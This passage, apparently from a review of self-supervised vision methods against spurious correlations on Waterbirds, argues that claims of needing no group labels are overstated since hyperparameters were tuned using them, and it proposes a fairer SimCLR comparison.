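| Matched batches | None | None on Waterbirds |
| Generated backgrounds | Class and group labels, and that the background is spurious | Yes, from ImageNet weights |

"None" applies only to the self-supervised stage, and even there it is too favourable to the methods. LateTVG needs a pruning rate and a starting layer, which were chosen in the 2022 version using group labels on validation data. Learning-speed sampling also needs a percentile and a value of $\gamma$. Someone who doesn't know the spurious feature can't calculate worst-group accuracy and would have to choose these settings by average accuracy, which may favour a different encoder.

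Only the studies of resampling and LateTVG include both a balanced probe and a supervised network trained from random weights. Resampling gave no consistent gain, and LateTVG's largest reported gain is not credible. Learning-speed sampling has the most consistent evidence, but its gains are only a few points and its probes are biased.

Generated backgrounds have the strongest theoretical case, and a fairer test would be simple to run. Researchers could train SimCLR from random weights on the generated pairs, freeze the encoder and fit a balanced probe. Comparing the result with a supervised network trained on the same images would show whether better pairs can replace labels or whether the new images help both encoders equally.
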